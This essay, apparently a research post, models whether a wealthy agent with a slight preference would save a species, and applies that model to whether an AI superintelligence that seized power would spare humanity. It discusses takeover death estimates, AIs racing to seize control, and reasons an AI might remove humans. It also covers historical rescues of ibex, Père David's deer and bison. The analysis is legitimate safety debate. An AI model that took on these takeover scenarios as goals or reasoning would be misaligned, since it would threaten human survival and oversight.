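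Vladimir Nesov's view in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) is closer to Christiano's. He thinks most people would not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. An AI that learned from human writing might care about humans about as much, and he thinks that would be enough for it to keep them alive, though he expects humans to lose nearly everything else. A commenter called this a very fragile balance, since an AI that valued humans a little less would let them go extinct, and one that valued them a little more would give them a real share of power.

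None of these estimates comes from measurement. Greenblatt described his notes as low-effort, and one reader said they had no idea how seriously to take the percentages. Still, the gap between 1 per cent and 50 per cent is narrower than the original gap, and both figures are far higher than the chance that all the parts of a perfectly correlated mind would turn out kind.

The reader who gave 1 per cent made an argument that also applies to the lottery. An AI that cared about humans for their own sake would be the product of fairly successful training, and such an AI would be less likely to seize power. If so, the AIs that do seize power are less likely to care about humans than the typical AI that companies might build. Greenblatt thinks a small preference for leaving others alone could easily arise from ordinary commercial training, without any serious effort to produce it. A takeover would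 then be weaker evidence that an AI lacks this preference.

Averages can mislead here too. Greenblatt guesses that such a takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), argues that the outcomes are much more polarised, with either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argues this partly because humans would fight back, and he thinks expanding industry is unlikely to kill them incidentally.

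### Several powerful agents

Suppose the lottery picks several winners instead of one, and they share the $100 billion equally. Each has a 5 per cent chance of caring, and those who care would give 0.2 per cent of their wealth.

| Number of owners | Chance that at least one cares | Most that each caring owner would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 per cent | $200 million |
| 10 | 40 per cent | $20 million |
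| 50 | 92 per cent | $4 million |
| 100 | 99.4 per cent | $2 million |
| 200 | 99.996 per cent | $1 million |

With up to 200 owners, one caring owner can afford the $1 million rescue alone, so the owners are very likely to form a privileged group in Olson's sense. A hundred owners chosen at random protect the species almost as reliably as a million taxpayers, and nobody has to organise a tax. They may still hesitate, because about five of them will care and each may hope that another pays. Above 200 owners, no caring owner with an average share can pay alone, so the problem of collecting contributions returns.

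This assumes that one owner who cares can save the species. Often the other owners can also destroy it, for example by cutting down the forest where it lives. If any owner who doesn't care would do that, and nobody can stop them, the species survives only if every owner cares. For ten owners the chance of that is about one in ten trillion, compared with 5 per cent for a single owner. Adding owners therefore makes the species much less safe in this case, whereas it makes the species much safer when one owner is enough to protect it.

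A caring owner can protect the species by paying the others to leave it alone. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how groups with different values might share the future, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill imagine a millionaire who loves coins bearing Julius Caesar's portrait. He has a tiny fraction of the world's money but ends up with most of the coins, because the other collectors would rather have the cash. In the same way, a minority that cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds better. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider minorities as small as one in a million.

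They expect smaller gains when each side values resources linearly, doesn't mind delay, and has its own exact idea of the best use for everything. An owner who can always find an equally good use for another dollar won't sell the forest at a discount out of goodwill. But that owner should still sell for the full price of the timber, which someone who wants to save the species can pay if they are rich enough.

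Trade depends on agreements that hold. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligence could make contracts much harder to break, which would help small minorities. Greenblatt considers what happens if it doesn't. Several AIs that can't coordinate might be locked in an industrial race, and any that stopped to protect humans would lose a substantial part of its resources. A commenter on his notes adds that each AI would have a reason to seize control before its rivals could, and might accept riskier plans to do it.

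Agents that spend nothing on others grow faster, but for steady growth the effect is tiny. An agent whose growth is slower by one part in a million will be only about 0.007 per cent behind after its rivals have doubled in size a hundred times. Some people conclude that competition would wear away any trace of kindness, and that danger is greater when timing decides everything, since a month's delay could lose an agent the whole contest.

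Having more agents also raises the chance that one of them is hostile. If each of ten owners has a 1 per cent chance of actively wanting the species gone, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 per cent. Greenblatt makes a similar point about AIs that have escaped human control. If there are more of them, in different situations, it is more likely that one would benefit from mass deaths.

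These figures assume that the owners' preferences are independent. Ten owners picked from a varied human population might come close to that, but ten copies of one AI system would probably either all care or all not care, so they would give the species about the same chance as one owner. Systems that different companies trained on much the same human writing would fall in between.

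## What a slight preference has to outbid

An owner who cares a little about a species will save it only if the owner prefers that to anything else the same resources would buy. That preference depends on how many resources the rescue takes and on what exactly the owner wants to exist. The most detailed arguments about both concern superintelligence, with humanity as the threatened species. In those arguments, a rescue could take around a billionth of the owner's resources, compared with one part in 100,000 for the $1 million rescue in the earlier example.

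### The price of Earth's sunlight

Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. At a distance d from the Sun, the light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², and Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is the planet's radius. Earth's share is therefore (r/d)²/4, with a radius of about 6,400 kilometres and a distance of about 150 million kilometres.

A superintelligence might one day surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere, which would leave Earth in the dark. Some people expect it to leave a gap for Earth, because it would lose so little sunlight by doing so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) compares this to expecting the French billionaire Bernard Arnault to give you $77 because he has $170 billion. That is about the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault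 could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted to, but Yudkowsky thinks the purchase would depend almost entirely on his wanting the cookie and very little on his having $170 billion.

Under the decision rule for a single holder, Yudkowsky's comparison is exactly right if the owner places no value on the species (e = 0). However wealthy, such an owner would pay nothing to save it. The comparison is a good answer to the people Yudkowsky was addressing, who think the size of the Solar System would protect humanity even from an AI that didn't care about humans at all.

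If e is small but positive, wealth can matter a great deal. An owner whose value is logarithmic in resources pays for the rescue whenever e is larger than the share of its resources that the rescue costs. For an owner of the Sun's whole output, that threshold is one in 2.2 billion. The million people in the example each had an e of one in 10,000, which is 220,000 times higher than this threshold. If value is linear in resources, wealth again makes no difference.

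Several readers objected to the choice of Arnault. One estimated that he has given around $100 million to charity, which would cover the $77 about 1.3 million times. Another pointed out that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which is easier to grant than a request for a gift. A third thought that Arnault would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species and that he turns down individuals because he couldn't afford to pay everybody.

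Yudkowsky's answer is that even if Arnault spent $77 each on random things, he would run out of money before he had paid for three billion of them, and there are far more things than that to pay for. This argument holds for random spending, but an owner with even a faint interest in living things would have far fewer things to pay for.

The list might still be long. One commenter imagined a superintelligence explaining that humans are only one of its many predecessors, and that if it spared an Earth for them, every earlier AI system would want one too. An owner that set aside one ten-thousandth of its resources for such claims could satisfy 220,000 of them, if each took as much as Earth's sunlight. With a billion equally good claims, humanity's chance of having its own satisfied would be about one in 4,500.

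### An owner that can always use more energy

Yudkowsky also expects a powerful AI to want resources without limit. He suggests that training could leave an AI with goals in "a hundred pieces", and at least one piece would probably always do a little better with one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule). That would be enough to make the AI want a Dyson sphere. He doesn't expect laziness to last either, since the easiest course for a lazy AI might be to build a hard-working one. The chess program Stockfish fights for every pawn without passion, and a version that gave pawns away once it was sure of winning would be no simpler to build.

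The argument about pieces is plausible. If each of a hundred pieces independently had a 5 per cent chance of always gaining from more energy, the chance that at least one did would be 99.4 per cent. Christiano's argument about traces of kindness uses the same formula.

But the hungry piece only makes the AI want the whole Sun. The AI might still want humans to live more than it wants Earth's share of the Sun's output, the last 2.2-billionth. Suppose the AI values the whole output at one unit and any part of it in proportion to its energy. Earth's share is then worth one 2.2-billionth of a unit, and the AI leaves the gap for Earth's sunlight if it values human survival at more than that.

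With linear value, though, the amount an AI would give up for humanity stays the same as the AI grows. Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts humanity's average energy use in 2022 at about 20 terawatts, so the sunlight is roughly 8,500 times what people use. An AI running on a few data centres might seem generous if it would give up one large power station for humanity. If its value is linear, it would still give up only one power station after capturing the Sun, about 170 million times too little to justify leaving Earth its sunlight.

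Humans could live on much less energy than sunlight provides. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that 8 billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, need 800 gigawatts. That is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. They argue that the AI wouldn't spare even this unless it cared about the result more than "every other thing it could achieve with 800 gigawatts".

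The same decision rule applies here, with one qualification. The AI will already have devoted resources to its favourite projects, so human survival has to beat only the best of the remaining projects. If the AI has vast resources, that project will be very easy to beat, unless the AI's value is linear in resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that keeping forty-one stones in your house would cost next to nothing, and that you almost certainly don't do it. The stones are another case of a preference of zero. Their second example is that hardly anyone gives sugar to the nearest anthill. This comes closer to a slight preference, because some people do wish ants well, but the bother of thinking about it probably stops them.

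In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt acknowledges that people and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities that take few resources and have nothing to do with their other work, even when they hold them sincerely. He thinks an AI in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might be better placed to do so, and that it's plausible but unlikely that an AI would care slightly about humans and never get around to helping them.

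### Delay and heat

An AI that spared Earth would give up more than sunlight. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it would start out on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into probes for other stars. Leaving Earth alone would slow it down, and during the delay the expansion of the universe would carry galaxies permanently out of its reach.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts this loss at about one part in five billion for each year of delay. The figure comes from the size of the region that a spacecraft leaving now at nearly the speed of light could ever reach. The region's radius is about 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year every year. A sphere's volume falls by three times the percentage that its radius does, so the region loses about one part in 5.5 billion of its volume each year.

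Greenblatt thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Christiano had guessed something similar in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). With a month's delay, the AI would lose about one part in 60 billion of the resources it could reach.

The reachable region loses about three galaxies a year, so in absolute terms a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, that is 25 billion stars, while the sunlight amounts to one 2.2-billionth of a single star. An owner whose value is logarithmic in resources would hardly notice either loss. For an owner whose value is linear in resources and who can spread between galaxies, the delay is by far the larger loss.

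Christiano thinks industrial growth would damage Earth's climate long before a Dyson sphere became a problem. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam calculate that this waste heat averages about 0.04 watts for each square metre of Earth's surface, compared with the roughly 240 watts of sunlight the planet absorbs. But if energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight in about 870 years.

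In their model, the planet's temperature rises by this fraction:

ΔT/T = (1 + Q/A)^(1/4) − 1

Here T is the original surface temperature, measured from absolute zero, Q is the waste heat and A is the absorbed sunlight. When Q equals A, Earth warms by about 54 degrees Celsius. Balbi and Lingam conclude that a planet like Earth would stop being habitable within about 1,000 years. Better technology wouldn't postpone this for long. If machines gave off only a tenth as much heat for the energy they used, 1 per cent growth would cancel the improvement in about 230 years.

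An AI's industry could grow much faster than 1 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, waste heat would match the sunlight in about 90 years, and if energy use doubled every year, in about 13. An owner who wanted to spare the planet would have to move most of its industry into space before then, and would be delayed mainly by the time the move takes.

Collectors in space can also heat Earth. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) finds that a sphere of solar panels could work efficiently and let life continue on Earth only if it were built outside Earth's orbit. Such a sphere would let sunlight reach Earth but would trap heat. A complete one would warm Earth by 140 degrees, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters found that a partial sphere a little over twice as far from the Sun as Earth would keep the warming below 3 degrees,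 but it would collect only 4 per cent of the Sun's power.

If that were the best an owner could do, sparing Earth would mean giving up as much as 96 per cent of the Sun's output, about two billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. An owner with logarithmic value and no other star would lose 3.2 units of value (the logarithm of 25), and an e of one in 10,000 would be far too small to outweigh that. But only part of the 96 per cent is due to keeping Earth cool, because Peters's design was also limited by the silicon available in the Solar System. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that an owner could instead aim the collectors' heat away from Earth. They think preserving Earth is probably possible but would take effort.

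The table converts these costs into dollars for the owner of $100 billion.

| What the owner gives up | Share of its resources | Equivalent out of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy for 8 billion people | Two in a quadrillion of the Sun's output | 0.02 cents |
| Enough to keep humans only as digital copies of their brains (Greenblatt) | About one in a trillion of everything it could reach | 10 cents |
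| A month's delay | One in 60 billion of the galaxies it could reach | $1.70 |
| A year's delay | One in five billion of the galaxies it could reach | $20 |
| Earth's sunlight | One in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output | $45 |
| Preserving Earth's environment (Greenblatt) | Less than one in a billion of everything it could reach | Less than $100 |
| Collecting no more than 4 per cent of the Sun's power | 96 per cent of the Sun's output | $96 billion |

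Every item except the last is at least 10,000 times cheaper than the $1 million rescue. An owner who could reach billions of galaxies would lose less by giving up the whole Sun than by being delayed a month, unless it needed the Sun's energy to get started.

All of this assumes a patient owner. Suppose it values everything 1 per cent less for each year it has to wait. If it waits a month, it loses about 0.08 per cent of all the value it hopes to achieve, which is 50 million times as much as it loses in galaxies. An owner who would give up one ten-thousandth of that value for humanity would wait less than four days. Greenblatt lists impatience among the reasons a slight preference might fail, though he adds that an impatient AI would also have less reason to seize power.

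Soares argues that an AI might also get rid of humans because, having built one superintelligence, they might build a second. A commenter replied that several AI guards for every person would use little more energy than feeding the people. If guarding and housing everyone took a hundred times as much energy as their food, the total would still be two parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output.

### Which version of the species

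The cheaper options in the table get the owner something different from the more expensive ones. The owner can keep Earth's plants growing for $45, or feed people in a shelter for a fraction of a cent. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very small motivation might choose the shelter and boil the oceans. An owner who wanted snow leopards to exist could settle for a few dozen in a zoo. If the cheaper version satisfies the owner's preference, the owner has no reason to pay for the mountains as well.

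An owner may also like some altered version better than the original. Soares raised this point against Christiano in their 2023 exchange. He used "pseudokindness" to mean a tiny budget for what weak agents want, because he thought "kindness" carried too much baggage. He wrote that he might pay $5 to satisfy all the fish, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into beings who understood friendship. He argued more generally that an agent can fail to spend even a trillionth of its resources on something because it prefers a similar alternative.

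Lowering the price doesn't solve this. Suppose the owner would pay up to $10 million for snow leopards as they are and up to $12 million for snow leopards that never kill a herder's goats, and either costs $1 million. It chooses the altered ones, because it gains $11 million from them instead of $9 million. Even if the original leopards cost nothing, it would gain only $10 million from them, so it would still choose the altered ones. A low price helps the species only against unrelated uses of the money, since the altered version is usually cheap too.

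The owner could buy both. Soares imagined Christiano proposing this for an alien civilisation, with one copy having its wishes granted and the other being taught about friendship. Soares was sceptical. Whether the owner buys both kinds of leopard depends on how much the original ones are worth to an owner who already has the others. If they are worth $2 million, the owner pays for both. If they are worth $50,000, the originals die out, even though this owner would have paid $10 million for them if they had been the only option.

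Stronger caring can even make things worse if it is aimed at the wrong thing. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that an AI might care a great deal about an extremely distorted version of people, in which case the danger is a "pleasuredome" or something stranger.

Human conservation has the same weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares note on the website If Anyone Builds It that people not only favour pandas but would rather lose some species altogether, such as the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills half a million children a year. People might alter other species, such as screwworm flies, which lay their eggs in living animals, where the larvae eat their way out. With good enough technology, people could give the victims an anaesthetic or make the flies lay their eggs in plants. Similarly, an AI might edit loneliness or music out of humans.

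Christiano thought this misdescribed how people help. If they try to help some creatures and the creatures really dislike it, most people try something else. He thought some utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, might continue anyway, but that this was unusual. An AI could notice that humans object to dying without having a perfect theory of what they want. Another participant added that a helper who feared doing damage could always leave the aliens alone.

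Soares replied that the creatures might never object. They could welcome each change and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. This is a real worry about a very capable helper that keeps intervening, but an agent with a very slight preference may be less likely to keep intervening than one with a strong preference.

Christiano's reply also assumes that the creatures can communicate clearly. Humans could object to an AI's plans for them, but a snow leopard can't tell anyone that it would rather keep hunting goats. And someone who values a species' existence may not care about the animals' wishes at all. A person who wants snow leopards to exist because they are beautiful might see nothing wrong with altering them to be more beautiful.

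### Many ideas of the same species

In a large group, some people will want the species left as it is. Suppose engineers offer to make screwworm flies gentler, and 150,000 people in a society of a million would each pay $10 to keep the original fly. Together they would pay $1.5 million, which would cover the $1 million cost of maintaining a wild population if the society can collect the money. The other 850,000 could have the gentler fly elsewhere. If a lottery instead gave everything to one of the million people, the original fly would have only a 15 per cent chance of being kept.

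People who want changes may also disagree about which ones. If the 850,000 split evenly among a hundred designs, each design has 8,500 supporters and $85,000, and none gets built. Only the original then has enough support, though 85 per cent of people would prefer something else. It has an advantage because everyone already knows what it is, while people who dislike it have to agree on a replacement.

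With a single holder, no disagreement protects the original. The holder builds its favourite of the hundred designs. If its preferences are jumbled, part of it might want the original, but that part would need its own budget.

The crowd's advantage depends on keeping the versions of the fly apart. If engineers could release a gene that spread through every wild screwworm, one determined group could alter the species for everyone. A million people with access to that technology would be more dangerous to the original fly than one owner, unless a law stopped them, and that law would have to protect flies that most voters would like to change.

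### Sparing a species for what it produces

People keep some species for reasons other than existence value. A farmer keeps cows for milk and might feel nothing if they were gone, provided the milk kept coming. Keeping a species for such a reason costs the owner nothing on balance as long as it earns more than the alternative use of its land, so the owner doesn't have to outbid anything to keep it.

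Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, builds a model of this kind. A superintelligence cares nothing for humans but wants the zinc they produce, and humans can neither punish it nor flee. In each period it can trade with them, take everything, or tax them and leave enough that they keep working. It never trades, because taxing pays better. Taking everything brings in S at once but only a smaller amount, s, in each later period, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce much. Taxing brings in T every time. If δ is what a dollar in the next period is worth to the AI now, it taxes when:

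δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Suppose a superintelligence can either seize $100 now and $10 a year afterwards, or collect $40 a year in tax. It will choose the tax if next year's dollar is worth at least 67 cents to it today. Thompson borrows the idea from Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting stake in a country's output has a reason not to ruin it. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and so to behave as a "rational autocrat".

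The obvious objection is that the owner could instead remove the humans and use their land and sunlight itself. Suppose that machines on the same land would bring in nothing in the first year, while they are being built, and $60 a year after that. This beats collecting $40 a year in tax if a dollar next year is worth more than 67 cents to the owner today, which is the same threshold as before. With these numbers, any owner patient enough not to plunder the humans is also patient enough to replace them. Thompson's conclusion therefore depends on human output being worth more to the AI than whatever it could produce in their place.

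Thompson gives a reason why it might be. Even if the AI could make zinc better than humans, its computing power might have more valuable uses, so it would gain by leaving the zinc to them. This is the principle of comparative advantage, and Yudkowsky had already attacked its use in this debate. In his example, one country needs fewer hours than another to make either hot dogs or buns. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, the first works 26 hours and the second 50. If they specialise and trade, they work 25 and 45.

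Both countries gain, but the example assumes that the second country's people and land stay where they are. It leaves out the possibility that the first country would gain more by taking the land. Yudkowsky notes that when Europeans reached the Americas, the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. Humans would have to produce something that the AI valued more than what it could do with 174,000 terawatts of sunlight. He compares the hope of doing so to selling Arnault an Oreo for $77 when Arnault can buy the same cookie elsewhere for much less.

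Thompson has two further arguments for a weaker position. If the AI has only one chance to take from humans, humans can refuse to produce more than they need to live on. A patient AI would then pay them in advance, since it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. And if the AI doesn't want anything humans have but harms them as a side effect, they could pay it to stop. The first argument works only while the AI wants the zinc. The second works only if humans own something worth offering, and under a single holder they own nothing.

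An owner might also keep a species in case it turns out to be useful later. Krutilla's argument that extinction closes off choices applies even to an owner who doesn't care about the species. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compares humanity to an inherited work of art that costs a dollar a year to store and that a collector might one day want. For an AI, the collector could be an alien civilisation that cares about humans, or that wants evidence that the AI doesn't betray those who helped it. This could justify keeping humanity if doing so took very few resources. But a civilisation that wanted humans might accept frozen copies of a few thousand, and one that wanted evidence of good faith would need some way to check that it wasn't fake.

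Soares uses cows and horses to show how animals can stop being useful to people. He thinks cows survive partly because people can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful, and that their numbers may collapse when laboratories can grow meat. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived. Horses with no economic use remain because some people like having them around.

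## Rulers and landowners who kept a species alive alone

A few times in the last two centuries, nearly all the surviving animals of a species have lived on land that one ruler or landowner controlled, and their survival depended largely on what that person wanted. These are the closest real cases to one agent owning everything.

### The king's ibex

The Alpine ibex, a wild goat with long curved horns, tends to climb to steep ground instead of running away when it sees a hunter, which gave it little protection against guns. Mountain people ate its meat, used its hide and horns, and drank its blood as medicine. By the early nineteenth century no more than a hundred ibex remained, all around the Gran Paradiso massif in north-western Italy (Brambilla, von Hardenberg and colleagues, 2020, *Distribution, status, and recent population dynamics of Alpine ibex Capra ibex*).

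In 1821 the Savoy government banned ibex hunting. Bruno Farinelli, who studies the royal hunt at the court of Savoy, writes in the University of Antwerp's *Waiting for the Paradise* (2021) that this was the dynasty's first law with a specifically conservationist purpose. According to an article by the historian Wilko Graf von Hardenberg for the Environment & Society Portal, poaching continued almost unabated until King Victor Emmanuel II set up a hunting reserve between 1850 and 1856. The king could not simply take the land, so the reserve relied on a complicated system of tenancies with private owners.

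The main difference was that the king paid for guards, some of them former poachers, according to National Geographic (2015). He also paid other local people to organise the hunts. Between 1860 and 1900 the royal house built or restored 325 kilometres of mule tracks linking five hunting houses, all at 2,000 metres or higher, according to Gran Paradiso National Park. The king also bought Sarre Castle as a base for his trips (Valle d'Aosta Heritage).

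Victor Emmanuel protected ibex for hunting rather than for their existence alone. *Of kings and Alpine ibex*, an account by geneticists who study the animals, says that he killed many thousands and decorated the castle with their horns. Even so, the herd grew to about 3,000 by the start of the twentieth century, because the guards kept everyone else out.

The king's love of hunting also put the species at risk. Switzerland had lost its own ibex by then, and in 1875 its parliament made their return a goal in the first federal hunting law. The Swiss government tried to buy animals from Italy, but Swissinfo reports that the king refused to sell. Giacometti (2006), in *Vor 100 Jahren*, explains that the Italian kings wanted to keep ibex hunting to themselves, which blocked the animal's return to Switzerland for decades.

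Switzerland got its ibex from Aosta Valley poachers, who stole newborn kids, fed them by hand and carried them over the mountain passes. A wildlife park in St Gallen bought the first ones in June 1906, with the encouragement of the Swiss interior ministry. The first herd went into the wild in 1911. By the Second World War, that park and another near Interlaken had bought nearly 100 smuggled kids.

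Disease or war could destroy a single herd of ibex, so someone who valued the species' existence would have welcomed a second. But a second herd was a loss to a hunter who valued having what nobody else had. An owner's slight preference for a species can therefore keep it alive and still lead the owner to reject a cheap way of making it safer.

### When the king gave up the reserve

Victor Emmanuel III, the founder's grandson, cared less about hunting, and the Crown was short of money after the First World War. In 1919 he offered the 2,100 hectares of the reserve to the Italian state for a national park. The state created the park only in December 1922. In the meantime, Hardenberg writes, hunters in military dress roamed the old reserve with machine guns.

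The park then did well under an independent commission until 1934, according to its official history. After that, the agriculture ministry ran it directly and laid off the local guards, and the army held manoeuvres there. The Second World War followed, and by 1945 only 416 ibex remained, about a seventh of the number at the start of the century. The herd began to recover after Renzo Videsott took charge of the park, and an independent authority took over in 1947.

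Giacometti thinks the ibex would probably have survived even if Switzerland had done nothing in the twentieth century. But in 1945 the Swiss herds were a valuable safeguard against extinction, and they existed only because poachers had stolen ibex from the king.

### The emperor's deer and the duke's

Chinese rulers kept Père David's deer, or milu, in their parks from at least the fifth century BC, as a mark of status and for venison. In 1865 the French missionary Armand David found a herd in the imperial hunting park outside Beijing, and several European collections later obtained animals from it. A flood struck the park in 1894, and hunting after the flood and during the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 wiped out the herd (Turvey, Barnes and colleagues, 2017, *Imperial trophy or island relict?*).

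Only the milu in Europe remained. The 11th Duke of Bedford gathered the last 18 at Woburn Abbey, his English estate, and only 11 of them could breed. In the 1980s Woburn sent 38 deer back to the site of the emperor's park. By 2004 there were more than 3,000 milu worldwide, according to *Draft genome of the milu (Elaphurus davidianus)*.

The duke's rescue may be the best example of a slight preference saving a species. He was president of the Zoological Society of London, already kept deer, and had plenty of grass. Feeding 18 more can't have taken much of his fortune, so under the decision rule for a single holder he did not have to care much about saving them. He presumably enjoyed looking at them, which counts as a use, but nobody would have stopped him from letting them die out.

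The emperor's part in saving the milu is less impressive than people used to think, because wild milu were still alive when David first saw the captive herd. In the usual account, the imperial herd had outlived the wild deer by centuries, or even millennia. Turvey and colleagues tested the skins of two fawns that a British naturalist had obtained from hunters on the southern island of Hainan in 1868. He had taken them for another species, but their DNA showed that they were milu.

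The better-preserved skin also differed very little from the descendants of the Beijing herd. In one gene the difference was 0.26 per cent, compared with 1.05 per cent among populations of a closely related deer. Turvey and colleagues conclude that the emperor's deer probably came from Hainan fairly recently. They can't be sure, because nobody has DNA from the extinct wild herds of the mainland. But this was probably not a case of rulers protecting a species alone for a thousand years.

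### The tsars' bison

By the end of the nineteenth century, only two wild populations of European bison remained, one in the western Caucasus and the other in Białowieża Forest, on today's border between Poland and Belarus. Russia had taken over the whole forest in 1795, and the tsars hunted there. Their bison caused losses for people who had no say in the matter. *Transition from traditional to modern forest management shaped the spatial extent*, a study of grazing in the forest, mentions peasants who sought compensation for horses that bison had killed. According to the document recording their claims, the horses should not have been there.

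German troops occupied the forest in 1915, and the last tsar abdicated in 1917. The last wild bison of the lowland subspecies was shot in 1919 and the last one in the Caucasus in 1927, according to *Complex Admixture Preceded and Followed the Extinction of Wisent in the Wild*. The loss of the tsars' protection was probably not the only cause, since the species had been declining for a very long time. *Millennial processes of population decline, range contraction and near extinction* describes a continuing debate about whether the final collapse was sudden or the end of a long decline.

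Several dozen bison survived in zoos and on private farms, and in 1923 conservationists decided to rebuild the species from them. *Demodex bialoviensis sp. nov.*, which describes a newly discovered mite specific to bison, reports 9,111 bison at the end of 2020, 6,819 of them roaming free. If the mite lives nowhere else, the people who rescued the bison also rescued the mite without knowing it existed.

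The ibex and the bison both lost their royal protectors around the end of the First World War, but only the bison died out in the wild. Although the ibex had bad years, the king had handed them to a functioning state, which eventually sent guards. No government had secure control of Białowieża during the war and its aftermath. A herd has to be guarded every year, because a few armed men can destroy it in a single season.

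Suppose each protector has a 10 per cent chance of failing in any decade, and that a protector's herd dies out when this happens. A species with one protector then has about a 12 per cent chance of lasting 200 years (0.9 to the power of 20). If there are two protectors who fail independently, and a surviving herd can restock the other before the next decade, the species dies out only if both fail in the same decade. The chance of this is 1 per cent per decade, so the species has about an 82 per cent chance of lasting 200 years. This supports the earlier point that coalitions outlast their members, and shows how much the king's refusal to sell could have reduced the species' chance of survival.

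### What a small herd loses

A species that recovers from a few animals does not regain all its genetic variety. In a simple model, a herd with N breeding animals loses 1/(2N) of its genetic variety in each generation, which is 0.5 per cent for 100 animals and about 4.5 per cent for 11. A herd that grows quickly therefore keeps most of its founders' variety, though it usually loses rare variants immediately.

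If an owner were satisfied with a few dozen animals in a zoo, the herd would gradually lose much of its genetic variety. Under the model, a herd of 30 breeding animals would keep only about 43 per cent of it after 50 generations, while a herd of 1,000 would keep about 97.5 per cent.

| Species | Animals behind today's population | Later count | What it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine ibex | About 100 | 55,297 in 2015 | At least 10 of 12 or more maternal lines |
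| Père David's deer | 11 to 13 | More than 3,000 in 2004 | Now less varied than red or sika deer |
| European bison | 12 | 9,111 in 2020 | In the lowland line, about 80 per cent of genes come from two animals |

The ibex figure for maternal lines comes from Horizons' *Diversity issues for ibex*. *Genetic Differentiation of Reintroduced Père David’s Deer (Elaphurus davidianus)* is the source for the comparison with other deer, and it also mentions that the 12th Duke of Bedford suspected that every living milu descended from a single male.

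Estimates of how inbred the bison are vary widely. *Genealogical analysis of European bison population revealed a growing up population* (Machová, Štruncová and colleagues, 2022) puts average inbreeding at about 17 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the offspring of a brother and sister. *Three new genes associated with longevity in the European Bison* gives almost 50 per cent for the lowland line and 28 per cent for the line that also has Caucasian ancestry. Gaps in the pedigrees may explain part of the difference, because missing ancestors make animals look less closely related than they are.

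Inbreeding can harm a herd's health, but it can also make the most harmful mutations rarer. These mutations often do damage only when an animal inherits two copies. Inbreeding makes that more common, so more of the animals that carry them die or fail to breed. Mildly harmful mutations can instead spread by chance in a small herd. In *Purging of highly deleterious mutations through severe bottlenecks in Alpine ibex*, Grossen, Guillaume and colleagues (2020) compared 60 genomes from ibex and related goats and found both effects in the ibex. They warned that even populations of about 1,000 can build up mildly harmful mutations.

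Founding new herds reduced the ibex's genetic variety further. Most of today's ibex populations went through two to four bottlenecks, because people started new herds with a few animals from earlier ones. They once moved 25 ibex from Gran Paradiso to the Maritime Alps, and only six bred. Grossen, Biebach and colleagues found that the original herd had kept more variety than the herds founded from it (*Population genomics analyses of European ibex species show lower diversity*, 2017). Spreading a species out protects it against the loss of one owner, but each new herd should start with as many animals as possible.

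Père David's deer is a partial exception. The deer are highly inbred, but *A Novel HURRAH Protocol*, a study of their immune genes, reports no obvious sign that inbreeding has harmed them.

### Mao and the sparrows

A ruler may also want a species gone. In 1955, while China was drafting a plan for agriculture, farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows ate grain. Mao put sparrows on a list of four pests to eliminate nationwide, alongside rats, flies and mosquitoes. Scientists objected that sparrows also eat insects. The biologist Zhu Xi reminded Mao that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests, and had to import birds to replace them.

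Mao went ahead with the campaign against sparrows in 1958. Millions of people destroyed nests, shot birds with slingshots and banged pots to keep the sparrows from resting until they dropped from exhaustion. When the Polish embassy refused to let the sparrow-chasers in, people surrounded it and drummed for two days, until the staff had to clear away dead birds with shovels. The campaign killed about two billion sparrows in two years (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Campaigning for Extinction*).

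Frank and colleagues estimated the effect on the harvest. Nobody had counted the sparrows in each county beforehand, so they scored each county by how well its environment suited the birds. Before the campaign, the score had no relation to how much a county grew. Afterwards, a county one standard deviation higher on the score lost an extra 5.3 per cent of its rice and 8.7 per cent of its wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and suffer less from these insects, did better in such counties. The government also took more grain from the counties with the worst losses, because it expected killing sparrows to help the harvest.

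On this evidence, the campaign caused nearly two million deaths in a famine that killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. The estimate could be wrong if suitable counties differed in other ways that mattered after 1958. Frank and colleagues checked several possibilities, including steel production and farm machinery, and the result held up.

Mao seems to have objected to sparrows only mildly, because they ate grain, but he had enough power to act against them everywhere in China at once. An owner who felt the same way about a hundred ibex would have needed only a few hunters to kill them all.

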